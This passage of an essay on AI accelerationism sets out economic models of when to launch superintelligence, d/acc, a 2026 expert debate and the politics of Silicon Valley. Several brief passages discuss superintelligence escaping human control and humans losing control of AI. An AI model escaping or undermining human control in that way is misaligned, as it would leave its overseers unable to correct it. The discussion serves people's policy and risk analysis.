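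Counting future people gives the strongest case for patience. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated that each second's delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses at least 100 trillion potential lives. He still put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a short delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the lives that extinction would. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

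That conclusion assumes that nothing else wipes out humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching a superintelligence against the other dangers people face while waiting, such as nuclear war. If those other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year and a superintelligence could remove them, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the AI risk by at least about 0.1 percentage points, however many future people count. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, so better safety methods might only encourage them to launch sooner.

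### Jones's model of growth and extinction

AI might also make people much richer. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return. In his simpler model, society runs a powerful AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year carries a risk δ of extinction:

consumption = c₀e^(gT)

chance of survival = e^(−δT)

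Society does best if it stops when

v(c) = g / δ

In Jones's model, v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, and g/δ is the growth rate divided by the annual risk. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is now about 6. If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year at a 1 percent annual risk, g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption, then switch it off. If the annual risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones admits that he made up both risk figures, and experts' estimates differ by much more than these two do.

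The time it takes v to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra money stops making people better off. Jones uses a standard formula for well-being, or utility:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

The number γ sets the curvature, and ū is a constant that makes life better than death. When γ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With Jones's numbers, society should then run the AI for 40 years, until consumption has grown 55-fold, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, the same numbers make well-being equal to 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Well-being is 6 now and can't exceed 7, however much consumption grows. Society should then run the AI for only 4.5 years, until consumption is 57 percent higher, and accept a 4 percent risk of extinction.

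In a second model, society chooses once between adopting AI at a one-time risk and doing without it. With γ at 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent if AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, and only 7.1 percent if AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once. If AI also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises to about 30 percent in both cases, because the limit on how much wealth can improve people's lives does not apply to extra years of life. Andreessen's argument from growth, even if every step is right, therefore justifies only a small risk unless AI also makes people live longer.

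In this model, poorer people should accept more risk because they benefit more from extra consumption. By the same logic, the billionaires who fund accelerationism should be among the most cautious people. They aren't, which suggests that they think the risk is tiny, as Verdon does, rather than that they weigh it differently.

One of Jones's results seems to contradict Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, but the two works make different comparisons. When Jones gave the future much more weight, the acceptable risk for an AI that brought infinite wealth and halved the death rate rose from 30 percent to 91 percent. He compares AI now with no AI ever, so refusing it denies longer lives to every later generation. Bostrom compares AI now with AI later, so later generations get the longer lives either way. The 91 percent figure is therefore an argument against a permanent ban and has almost no bearing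 on a pause.

Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out safety research, which could make it best to wait until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024), in a post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, added this possibility to the model. In August 2025, he reported that an error in his code had stopped it from finding the best overall answer, and that the corrected code favored a pause in some cases. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, since nobody would be left to recover, and that view would lower all of Jones's cutoffs.

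His models also give society no chance to learn. Suppose a new system has a 10 percent chance of being deadly, and a year of tests would expose half of all deadly systems. Canceling the ones that fail would lower the risk by about 5 points, far more than the break-even figure, even if nobody made any system safer. Learning before deciding is valuable because waiting, unlike extinction, can usually be reversed. But testing lowers the risk only if the developer really would cancel a system that failed.

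### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom remarked in 2003 that people who care only about those now alive should put more weight on speed. He works out that case in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery. A better surgeon may come along, but the patient could die waiting.

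In his simplest calculation, people live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 percent. Like Jones's second model, this calculation compares launching now with never launching, so it is not an argument against waiting five years.

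His next model allows for waiting. People die at a rate m₀ before the launch and at a much lower rate m₁ after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks at a rate r as safety research advances. If the launch happens after t years, the average person can expect this many more years of life:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first part is the time people live while waiting. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the years that follow. The best waiting time is

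t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With a 20 percent initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. With a 50 percent initial risk, it is 9.4 years. Very slow safety progress favors an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does so because the work is soon finished.

The eight-month figure depends on a questionable simplification. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, because people have about 40 years left on average. At that rate, 200 million people would die in the first year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million. Most people alive today will die decades from now, and his model moves many of those deaths forward, so it greatly overstates how many people would die during a short wait. With the real death rate of about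 0.75 percent, his formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months, or closer to ten if one allows for people aging during the wait.

The result also depends on how people value their future. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent of itself each year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people discount future years by 3 percent annually, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again. Adding a mild aversion to gambling with their remaining years makes the best wait 4.4 years. Bostrom describes short delays as a fairly robust result, but this is true mainly when safety research makes good progress.

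In a more realistic version, safety research speeds up once a superintelligence exists, because researchers can study the real system. The best plan is then often to develop it quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He also adds safety tests, so this model includes some learning. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, developers can launch early when a system keeps passing, which shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk.

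No single launch date suits everyone. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose, so they should generally want an earlier launch, while healthy young people can wait for better odds. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favor launching sooner.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out the interests of people not yet born, which is its largest omission. In a note above the online version, Bostrom writes that he had planned to analyze these interests too but left them out for length, and that a full judgment would have to consider other factors. A participant in the online discussion of the paper defended the narrower approach, arguing that governments care little about people in future millennia, or even about living people in other countries. That governments behave this way doesn't make them right. And a 10 percent risk of extinction would look bad to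 most voters even if they thought only of their own children.

Bostrom does not claim that his models support a particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. Developers might move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in one dangerous leap once the pause ends. People who paused too early might refuse to pause again when it mattered, and a temporary pause might become permanent. All of these are plausible, and in some of them delay would raise the risk. But several depend on how governments design the pause, so they are also reasons to design it well.

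### Speeding up defenses first

All these models treat AI as a single technology that arrives sooner or later. In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In an earlier paper on growth and safety, Jones argued that societies may do best to redirect innovation toward life-saving technologies as they get richer. The order can matter even if every technology arrives eventually. A factory that can produce a new vaccine within weeks is far more useful if it opens the year before someone can design a virus at home than the year after.

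Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed this idea into a rival to e/acc. He published *My Techno-Optimism* in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto, and called his view d/acc. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delay does great harm, but he did not think every technology should be accelerated equally. He wanted people to build things that make protection easier than attack, such as air filters that stop infections, software that is hard to hack, and tools that help people check claims online. He preferred defenses that individuals and communities can run for themselves, because these do not require a world government to keep everyone safe. This answers Bayeslord's fear of global surveillance better than most precautionary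 advocates have.

In his January 2025 update, *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin conceded that these defenses might not be ready if superintelligence arrived within a few years. He proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI liable for the damage it does. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. The largest AI chips would stop working without weekly approval from international bodies, which could only approve all of the chips or none. Under d/acc, then, a pause is still an option if defenses don't improve quickly enough, though it becomes less necessary if they do.

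D/acc is also hard to apply to a tool with both defensive and offensive uses, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which finds flaws in software. Suppose the tool finds a flaw in a program that 1,000 hospitals use. If everyone gets the tool on the same day, attackers can break in within hours, while hospitals need weeks to test and install a patch. If the program's maker gets the tool a month early, perhaps 900 hospitals install the patch in time. Because the order of access determines whether the tool favors attackers or defenders, d/acc has to be a rule about who gets a tool first.

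The other 100 hospitals run old versions that nobody supports. The patch makes them less safe, because an attacker can compare the patched and unpatched programs to find the flaw. Another month's head start would not help these hospitals. Applying d/acc properly here would mean paying for new computers and for software that is secure from the start, which is slower and more expensive than delaying a release.

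Someone also has to choose who gets the head start. In spring 2026, the AI companies made that choice themselves, which conflicts with Buterin's preference for decentralization. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may need early access as much as a bank does, but is less likely to get it. The head start also ends once a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Even so, d/acc gives better guidance in this case than "faster" or "slower" does, because it focuses on the time and money defenders need. It is less helpful against a superintelligence that escapes human control, since nobody knows which defenses would work.

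### The November 2026 debate

By late 2026, much of the argument among AI researchers was about how soon AI might start improving itself. On November 27, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). They discussed an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and build better systems, which then speed up the research. Kokotajlo thinks there is a better than 50 percent chance that this produces AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20 percent and doubts that software improvements alone could keep the process going for long.

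Kokotajlo expects humans to lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially, though he does not think it likely that everyone will be dead by then. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. They also disagreed about how well powerful AI would treat people, and about whether the good behavior of most current models is much evidence of this. But they agreed on more than Patel had expected, including that the world needs a workable plan and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if safety may require a treaty.

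Their different forecasts need not lead to different policies. Suppose an intelligence explosion had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone (an invented figure). If a year's pause would halve that chance, it would lower the total risk by 5 points at Kokotajlo's odds of 50 percent and by 2 points at Erdil's 20 percent, both well above the break-even figure of 0.75. If the pause would cut the chance by only a twentieth, the reductions would be 0.5 and 0.2 points, both too small to justify it. In this example, the case for a pause therefore depends more on what researchers could achieve during it than on the disagreement about timing. Someone with Erdil's forecast could also reasonably save the pause for later, when it might achieve more.

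Two weeks earlier, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, had said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps months. The economics blogger Noah Smith reviewed the evidence in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic from the inside and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of a recent acceleration in the company's progress. Skeptics such as the writer Ramez Naam answer that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, and that each further advance costs more. The METR findings are strong evidence that AI already speeds up research, but they cannot show how long the speedup will last.

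Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks that going ahead at full speed has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano wants to pause improvements in frontier AI methods until security and alignment are good enough to continue.

Christiano raises a serious security problem for Bostrom's plan to develop superintelligence quickly and pause at the end. A company that held back a finished superintelligence would have to keep it secret throughout the pause, and Christiano thinks there is a good chance that someone would steal or leak the system or the methods behind it. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months ahead of their rivals, so a company acting alone could not wait long even without a theft. Christiano wants companies to improve their security before they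 build such a system, while there is less to steal.

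## Is accelerationism a form of Silicon Valley libertarianism?

Many accelerationists object to governments deciding whether to delay AI at all, and the harms and benefits of delay don't explain why. A common explanation, that they are libertarians who think the state should do little beyond protecting people and their property, is about half right. Accelerationists inherited a distrust of regulators from an older Silicon Valley tradition, but they tend to value growth more than liberty, and many welcome a powerful state when it speeds AI up.

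### The older tradition

Barbrook and Cameron (1995), media theorists in London, gave the tradition its best-known name in *The Californian Ideology*. They thought the American West Coast had combined the ideas of two groups that fought each other in the 1960s. The hippies contributed personal freedom and contempt for authority, and the business right contributed faith in markets. Believers could combine the two because they expected technology to deliver freedom by itself, so they never had to decide what kind of freedom they wanted. Some expected the internet to become an "electronic agora," where people would share information freely and govern themselves. Others expected a marketplace where anyone could become a successful entrepreneur.

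Parts of this resemble e/acc. Barbrook and Cameron report that the executive editor of *Wired* considered the market's invisible hand and Darwinian evolution to be the same thing. Beff Jezos argued for a similar view from physics 27 years later.

Barbrook and Cameron's main objection was that the government had paid for much of what these libertarians admired. IBM built its first programmable computer after a request from the Defense Department during the Korean War, and the internet depended almost entirely on federal money for about 20 years. When Japanese competitors threatened California's chipmakers in the 1980s, the chipmakers joined a state-sponsored cartel. Wired's publisher, Louis Rossetto, replied that the essay showed "a profound ignorance of economics." Barbrook and Cameron were largely right about the history, but Rossetto had a point about their remedy, since they recommended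 learning from Minitel, a French state network that the internet soon made obsolete.

The tradition's most famous text is *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996). John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist who co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote it in February 1996, just after President Clinton signed a law that punished online indecency with fines of up to $250,000. Barlow told the world's governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." He argued that they had neither the consent of the people online nor any real means of coercing them, because "there is no matter here." He said users would work out their own rules, starting from the Golden Rule.

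The Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules 16 months later, so a branch of government did more to protect free speech online than secession did. ECAEF's *Cyberspace at thirty* (2026) concludes that the modern internet has largely disproved Barlow's central claim. AI fits his view even less well, because its developers need land, chips and a lot of electricity, and governments have a say over all three.

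Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, was more pessimistic about politics. In *The Education of a Libertarian*, a 2009 essay for Cato Unbound, he wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He thought voters would never choose small government, and he blamed this partly on the growing number of welfare recipients and on women gaining the vote. He called these two groups "notoriously tough for libertarians." After an outcry, he added that he didn't want to take the vote from anyone but had little hope that voting would improve things. He proposed using technology to escape politics, through the internet, space travel and floating ocean settlements.

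Thiel's essay warned against believing that technology has "a momentum or will of its own" and will guarantee freedom, but e/acc's founders ignored the warning. He described a close race between technology and politics that one person's effort might decide. Someone who holds this view has to ask whether each new technology will make people freer. A system that lets one government read everyone's messages would count as progress by Verdon's measure, the scale of civilization, but not by Thiel's.

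### What technology founders believe

Famous essays are poor evidence of what most people in an industry think. The best survey of technology founders is in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, by Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra. In February 2017 they wrote to 4,245 founders and chief executives from a database of technology companies, and 691 replied. Most were millionaires, and their companies had together raised more than $19.6 billion. In the same week, the researchers also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

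The founders were mostly Democrats. About 75 percent supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 9 percent Donald Trump. On social issues they were as liberal as Democratic donors, with 96 percent in favor of same-sex marriage and 82 percent in favor of gun control. Most also supported redistribution. Eighty-three percent favored higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and 82 percent favored universal health care even if it raised taxes.

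On regulation they resembled Republican donors. Some 82 percent thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74 percent wanted labor unions to have less influence, compared with 18 percent of Democratic donors. Broockman and colleagues also asked people to choose between four combinations of policies:

| Preferred combination | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
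|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly and redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| Redistribute without tight regulation | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Regulate tightly without redistributing | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

A libertarian would choose "neither," as about a fifth of the founders did. Similarly, only 23.5 percent of founders agreed, in a separate question, that government should provide nothing except national defense and police. That question is less reliable, because 44 percent of ordinary Democrats also agreed, even though 90 percent of them favored redistribution when they had to choose between the four combinations. Some people probably agree with any statement that they should be left alone.

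Founders might oppose regulation simply because it costs them money. To test this, the survey asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber, the taxi app, to raise fares at busy times, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among the founders, 93 percent approved of Uber's increases and 96 percent of the florists', while most of the public called the florists unfair. So the founders were not just defending their own industry, though they may have been thinking as business owners. Computer science students at Stanford, who mostly didn't own businesses yet, gave similar answers. Among them, 57 percent wanted redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39 percent of Stanford biology students. On unions, however, the computer scientists agreed with other Democrats, so the founders' dislike of unions may come from being employers.

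The survey is a good guide to founders' views in 2017, but its questions covered taxis, drones and firing workers, not AI systems that might escape human control. A founder who opposes regulating Uber might still want the government to test an AI model that can design a virus.

American Affairs' *Rewriting the Californian Ideology* uses this survey to argue that Silicon Valley was never really libertarian. It compares the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants people to be free to pursue their own lives, with the Institute for Progress, a group close to the technology industry that wants faster scientific and industrial progress. The Institute for Progress also wants to remove many rules, but it wants to do so for the sake of progress, and it wants an effective government. That position describes accelerationists better than the libertarian label does. The essay goes too far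 in calling such values "collectivist," because founders who want to benefit society can still insist on deciding for themselves what benefits it.

### What technology workers believe

In *The high-tech elite*, Be'ery and Epstein (2025) studied European technology employees rather than American founders, using questions about personal values from the European Social Survey from 2012 to 2020. These workers tended to value openness to change, individual freedom and the welfare of people everywhere more than others did, and tradition less. Software developers differed most, while workers in other technical jobs had much the same values as managers and professionals elsewhere. An earlier version of the study, *The High-Tech Elite* (Be'ery and Epstein, 2023), found that the differences from the general population shrank after adjusting for age, sex, education and income, so part of what looks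 like a programming culture reflects the values of well-educated young men.

General values don't determine anyone's view of regulation, but a follow-up paper, *Let that sink in*, examined political attitudes directly. It found that technology workers in other countries tend to share the cultural liberalism of their American counterparts, but not their economic views or their distrust of the establishment. If writing software made people hostile to regulation, programmers elsewhere should be hostile too. The hostility probably comes more from American politics and the way American startups raise money.

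### What has changed since 2024

Several of the industry's most powerful people moved to the right. In *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, Malhotra (2023) suspected that founders were becoming more conservative because of Covid restrictions and disputes over race and free speech, but he had no survey to prove it. A year later he told The Hill that some prominent founders and investors had taken a "right-wing turn since around 2020." Musk, Andreessen and the investor David Sacks backed Trump in 2024, and Sacks then became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

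Money was part of the reason. Semafor's *How Trump won and Biden lost part of Silicon Valley* reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz called President Biden's plan to tax unrealized capital gains a major factor. Under such a tax, founders whose shares had risen in value could owe money before selling any. Semafor adds that venture capital might not have survived the tax, so the two men were objecting on behalf of their industry as well as their own wealth. Their objection also shows a limit to the founders' enthusiasm for redistribution, since the 2017 survey asked about taxing high incomes, not shares.

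Most tech employees did not follow their bosses to the right. *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (Riccardi, 2025) reported that Santa Clara County, which contains most of Silicon Valley, voted 68 to 28 percent for Kamala Harris. The county had moved 8 points toward Trump since 2020, but so had California as a whole. *Elon Musk's employees don't share his politics* (Jones, 2024) found that workers at X, Tesla and SpaceX gave overwhelmingly to Democrats while Musk was spending more than $75 million on Trump and other Republicans. *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley's Swing to the Right* (Hindustan Times) reported that about 80 percent of donations from the wider communications and electronics sector went to Democrats in that election cycle.

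The pattern held in the second quarter of 2026, when employees of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI gave $2.02 million to Democrats and $274,000 to Republicans, according to The Western Journal's *OpenAI Employees Dropped More Than $296K on Democrats While Republicans Got Nothing* (2026). About a third of the Democratic total came from two gifts to a group supporting Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wants AI regulated, so the totals make such giving look more widespread than it is. But they show that some people who build AI will donate to support stricter rules. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026) found the same in the first quarter's filings, especially among Anthropic's staff.

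Employees outnumber the investors but have far less money. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million to the 2026 elections, mostly to Republicans. The tech right is therefore a small part of the industry with a large share of its political influence. Its dislike of regulation was already common among founders in 2017, when most of them were Democrats. Its members mainly changed which party they trusted to act on that dislike.

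### Where accelerationists part from libertarians

Libertarians judge a policy first by whether the government should be involved at all, whereas accelerationists judge it by whether it will speed up technology. Both oppose most new rules for AI companies, so they differ mainly when the government offers to help. Andreessen's manifesto lists "statism" and "central planning" among its enemies, but many of his allies have supported or profited from policies that a strict libertarian would reject.

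Libertarians disagree about federal preemption of state AI laws. Accelerationists argue that without it, a company selling one model nationwide would have to follow the strictest state's rules, and that the Constitution gave Congress power over interstate commerce to prevent this. Adam Thierer, who wants almost no AI-specific law, agrees with them. Other libertarians object that people can leave a badly governed state much more easily than a badly governed country, and that differing laws let everyone see which ones work. They also argue that if Congress can block strict state rules, it can impose strict rules on the whole country once the other party wins.

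Defense contracts conflict less obviously with libertarianism, because even a minimal state needs an army. *Silicon Valley Goes To War* (Fang, 2026) describes how quickly the industry's attitude toward defense work changed. Venture capital investment in American defense startups grew more than tenfold between 2019 and 2024, to about $3 billion. In August 2024, Y Combinator, whose head Garry Tan had put "e/acc" in his profile, backed its first weapons company, which makes cheap anti-ship missiles for a possible war over Taiwan. Palantir's CEO, Alex Karp, argues that the country's best engineers wasted their talents on delivery apps instead of strengthening its military. He has a serious case if China is building autonomous weapons.

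Libertarians object that military tools are rarely used only in war. Software that finds soldiers in drone footage can also find protesters in street footage, and Palantir already sells to both the army and immigration authorities. The economist Robert Higgs argued in 1987 that governments gain powers in each crisis and give back only some of them afterward. Companies that depend on military contracts also have a reason to lobby for more military spending, whether or not the country needs it.

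Accelerationists and libertarians both want faster permits for data centers, but they disagree about subsidies. On permits, accelerationists can fairly say that the government caused many of the delays it is now removing. But in July 2025 Trump ordered officials to arrange financial support for large data centers, which could include loans, grants and tax breaks. Many states had already exempted them from sales taxes, and Virginia's exemption alone was worth $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Supporters say that computing power is as vital to national security as highways were in the 1950s and that other countries subsidize theirs. A libertarian would answer that the companies building these centers are among the richest in history, that investors will pay for any profitable project, and that taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for unprofitable ones.

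Government ownership is the hardest policy to reconcile with libertarianism. In August 2025, the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion in grants to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of almost 10 percent. The administration argued that taxpayers deserved a return on their money and that America needed its own chipmaker. Bernie Sanders, who had proposed something similar in 2022, approved. Senator Rand Paul, a libertarian-leaning Republican from Kentucky, asked whether the deal was a step toward socialism. His worry has a practical side, because the government now has a financial interest in Intel's success while it buys chips, sets export rules and regulates Intel's competitors.

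Accelerationists don't all support these policies. When an OpenAI executive suggested in November 2025 that the government might guarantee the industry's loans, Sacks took the orthodox libertarian position. He said there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other companies would replace any that failed. An accelerationist could also defend the policies as a temporary response to China's subsidies. But the same argument would justify almost any intervention for as long as China competes, so accepting it means giving up most of the libertarian principle.

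### Neoreaction and its friends in power

Neoreaction began with a libertarian problem: what to do if voters keep choosing big government. Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who started blogging as Mencius Moldbug in 2007, concluded that democracy had to be abolished. He argued that universities and the press, which he called "the Cathedral," really govern the United States by deciding which opinions are respectable. He wanted to replace democracy with states run like companies. Shareholders would own the state and appoint a chief executive with nearly absolute power, and residents would be customers who couldn't vote but could leave. Many small states would compete for residents, and Yarvin expected bad rulers to lose theirs.

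Nick Land developed these ideas in *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012), an essay that discusses Thiel's remark about freedom and democracy. Land preferred leaving a government one dislikes ("exit") to trying to change it ("voice"). The essay also contains long passages on race that many readers, including some libertarians, consider racist.

The comparison with companies fails because courts and police stop a company from trapping its customers, but no higher authority can stop a sovereign state from trapping its residents. A chief executive with an army could close the border, as East Germany did when too many of its people left. Leaving is also much easier for an investor with three passports than for a nurse with a mortgage.

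Solid but limited evidence connects Yarvin to powerful people. Thiel's venture fund and Andreessen's firm both invested in Tlon, Yarvin's software company, and Andreessen has called Yarvin a good friend. JD Vance, now vice president, worked for Thiel before entering politics and received about $15 million from him for his 2022 Senate campaign. On a podcast in 2021, Vance cited Yarvin by name and said Trump should fire every mid-level bureaucrat and replace them with "our people."

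These ties show that a few important people have read Yarvin and like some of his ideas, but not that they want a monarchy. Investors back many founders whose politics they don't share. Yarvin proposed in 2012 to "retire all government employees," and critics saw that plan in Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut the federal workforce in 2025. But Musk didn't need Yarvin's theory to make such cuts. He had already fired most of Twitter's staff in 2022, and Republicans have wanted a smaller civil service for decades. Yarvin complained that Trump's government was doing far too little.

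In *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*, Metcalf (2025) makes the much broader claim that the technology leaders around Trump assume humanity's fate is to live under AI overlords. His best evidence is Thiel's 2010 remark that technology can change the world without "having to constantly convince people." That is a plainly undemocratic aim. But Metcalf opens with a passage from Andreessen's manifesto that includes the line "All the machines work for us," which contradicts the claim about overlords. He also treats Land, Yarvin, Andreessen and Verdon as a single movement and mentions violent racist militias in the same discussion, although the militias share little with the others except the word "accelerationism."

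### TESCREAL and technofascism

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who both criticize accelerationists and effective altruists, have a theory about what the two movements have in common. By 2023 they had coined the name "TESCREAL," and in 2024 they set out the theory at length in a paper. The name is an acronym for seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanism, which wants to enhance human beings through technology
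- Extropianism, its libertarian branch from the 1990s
- Singularitarianism, which expects superintelligent machines to transform the world
- Cosmism, which wants to spread minds through space
- Rationalism, an online community devoted to better reasoning
- Effective altruism
- Longtermism

Gebru and Torres make three main claims. The first is that the movements share members, donors and ideas. The second is that the movements descend from the eugenics of the early 20th century, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism," was also president of the British Eugenics Society. The third is that the movements' hope for a utopia created by machines explains why companies try to build AI that can do everything. Gebru and Torres think nobody can properly test such a system, because nobody can list everything it is for. They would rather see companies build narrow tools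 with a defined purpose.

The first claim and the report of a shared vision are largely true. Bostrom, for instance, has been a leading figure in both transhumanism and longtermism. The second claim is weaker, because an idea's origins don't show whether it is right. Many early campaigners for birth control, for example, also supported eugenics. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 that the whole approach resembled a conspiracy theory and ignored the movement's left wing. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, is hostile to transhumanism but supports them on this point. He calls the movement a "broad church" and notes that its forerunners included the socialist scientists J.B.S. Haldane and J.D. Bernal.

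The label also groups Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would destroy a rogue data center by force, with bitter opponents who want no limits on AI at all. Torres replies that the two sides share an outlook and disagree only about risk. That may be true of their long-term hopes, but the disagreement about risk determines which laws they support. Thomas's division has the same problem. He sorts people into an "up wing" that wants to escape every natural limit and a "down wing" that accepts limits, and he places longtermists in the up wing, even though many of them want AI stopped.

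Gebru and Torres's best argument is about testing, and it doesn't depend on their claims about eugenics. A company can check a program that reads X-rays against known diagnoses, but it has no comparable set of correct answers for a system that might be used for tasks as different as writing software and giving medical advice. Accelerationists can reply that people supervise human employees whose jobs are equally open-ended, though an employee, unlike an AI system, can't make copies of himself.

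The charge of "technofascism" is more serious and less precise. The historian Janis Mimura used the term for the officials and engineers who ran industry in Japan's wartime empire, and several writers revived it in 2025 to describe the alliance between Trump and technology billionaires. They point to the merging of corporate and state power and to the contempt that writers such as Yarvin show for elected institutions. They can also cite Andreessen's manifesto, which paraphrases Filippo Tommaso Marinetti's Futurist manifesto of 1909 and lists him among its patron saints. In 1919, Marinetti helped write the founding program of Italian Fascism.

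The same manifesto names authoritarianism as an enemy and praises liberal democracies, which counts against calling it fascist. One patron saint is weak evidence of fascism, since Andreessen's list is long and includes free-market economists whom the Fascists would have despised. Fascism was also a mass movement that demanded sacrifice for the nation, whereas accelerationists are a small group who mostly want the state to leave entrepreneurs alone or buy their products. Calling accelerationists fascists also lumps venture capitalists who dislike audits together with people who want to abolish elections, much as "decel" lumps cautious engineers together with people who reject technology.

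Some of the conduct behind the charge deserves criticism whatever people call it. Officials who own shares in the companies they regulate have a conflict of interest, and a government that gathers citizens' records into one system can misuse those records. Critics can make both cases with evidence about particular contracts and databases, which courts and voters can act on. Voters were able to act in November 2026. Miller and colleagues report that Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas and that Democrats won nearly all of the state's major races.

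## What happened when accelerationists fought AI laws?

Technology founders had long disliked regulation, but until 2024 no American legislature had come close to passing a law on frontier models. That February, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced such a bill, SB 1047, and much of the industry spent the next seven months trying to stop it.

### California's SB 1047

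The bill applied to a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications) and cost more than $100 million, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Ten thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion operations a second, would need nearly four months to reach 10^26.

SB 1047 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm," which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* summarizes as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers also had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The law firm Pillsbury put the maximum penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations.

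Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists to work on SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz also launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Elon Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic cautiously favored it after Wiener amended it.

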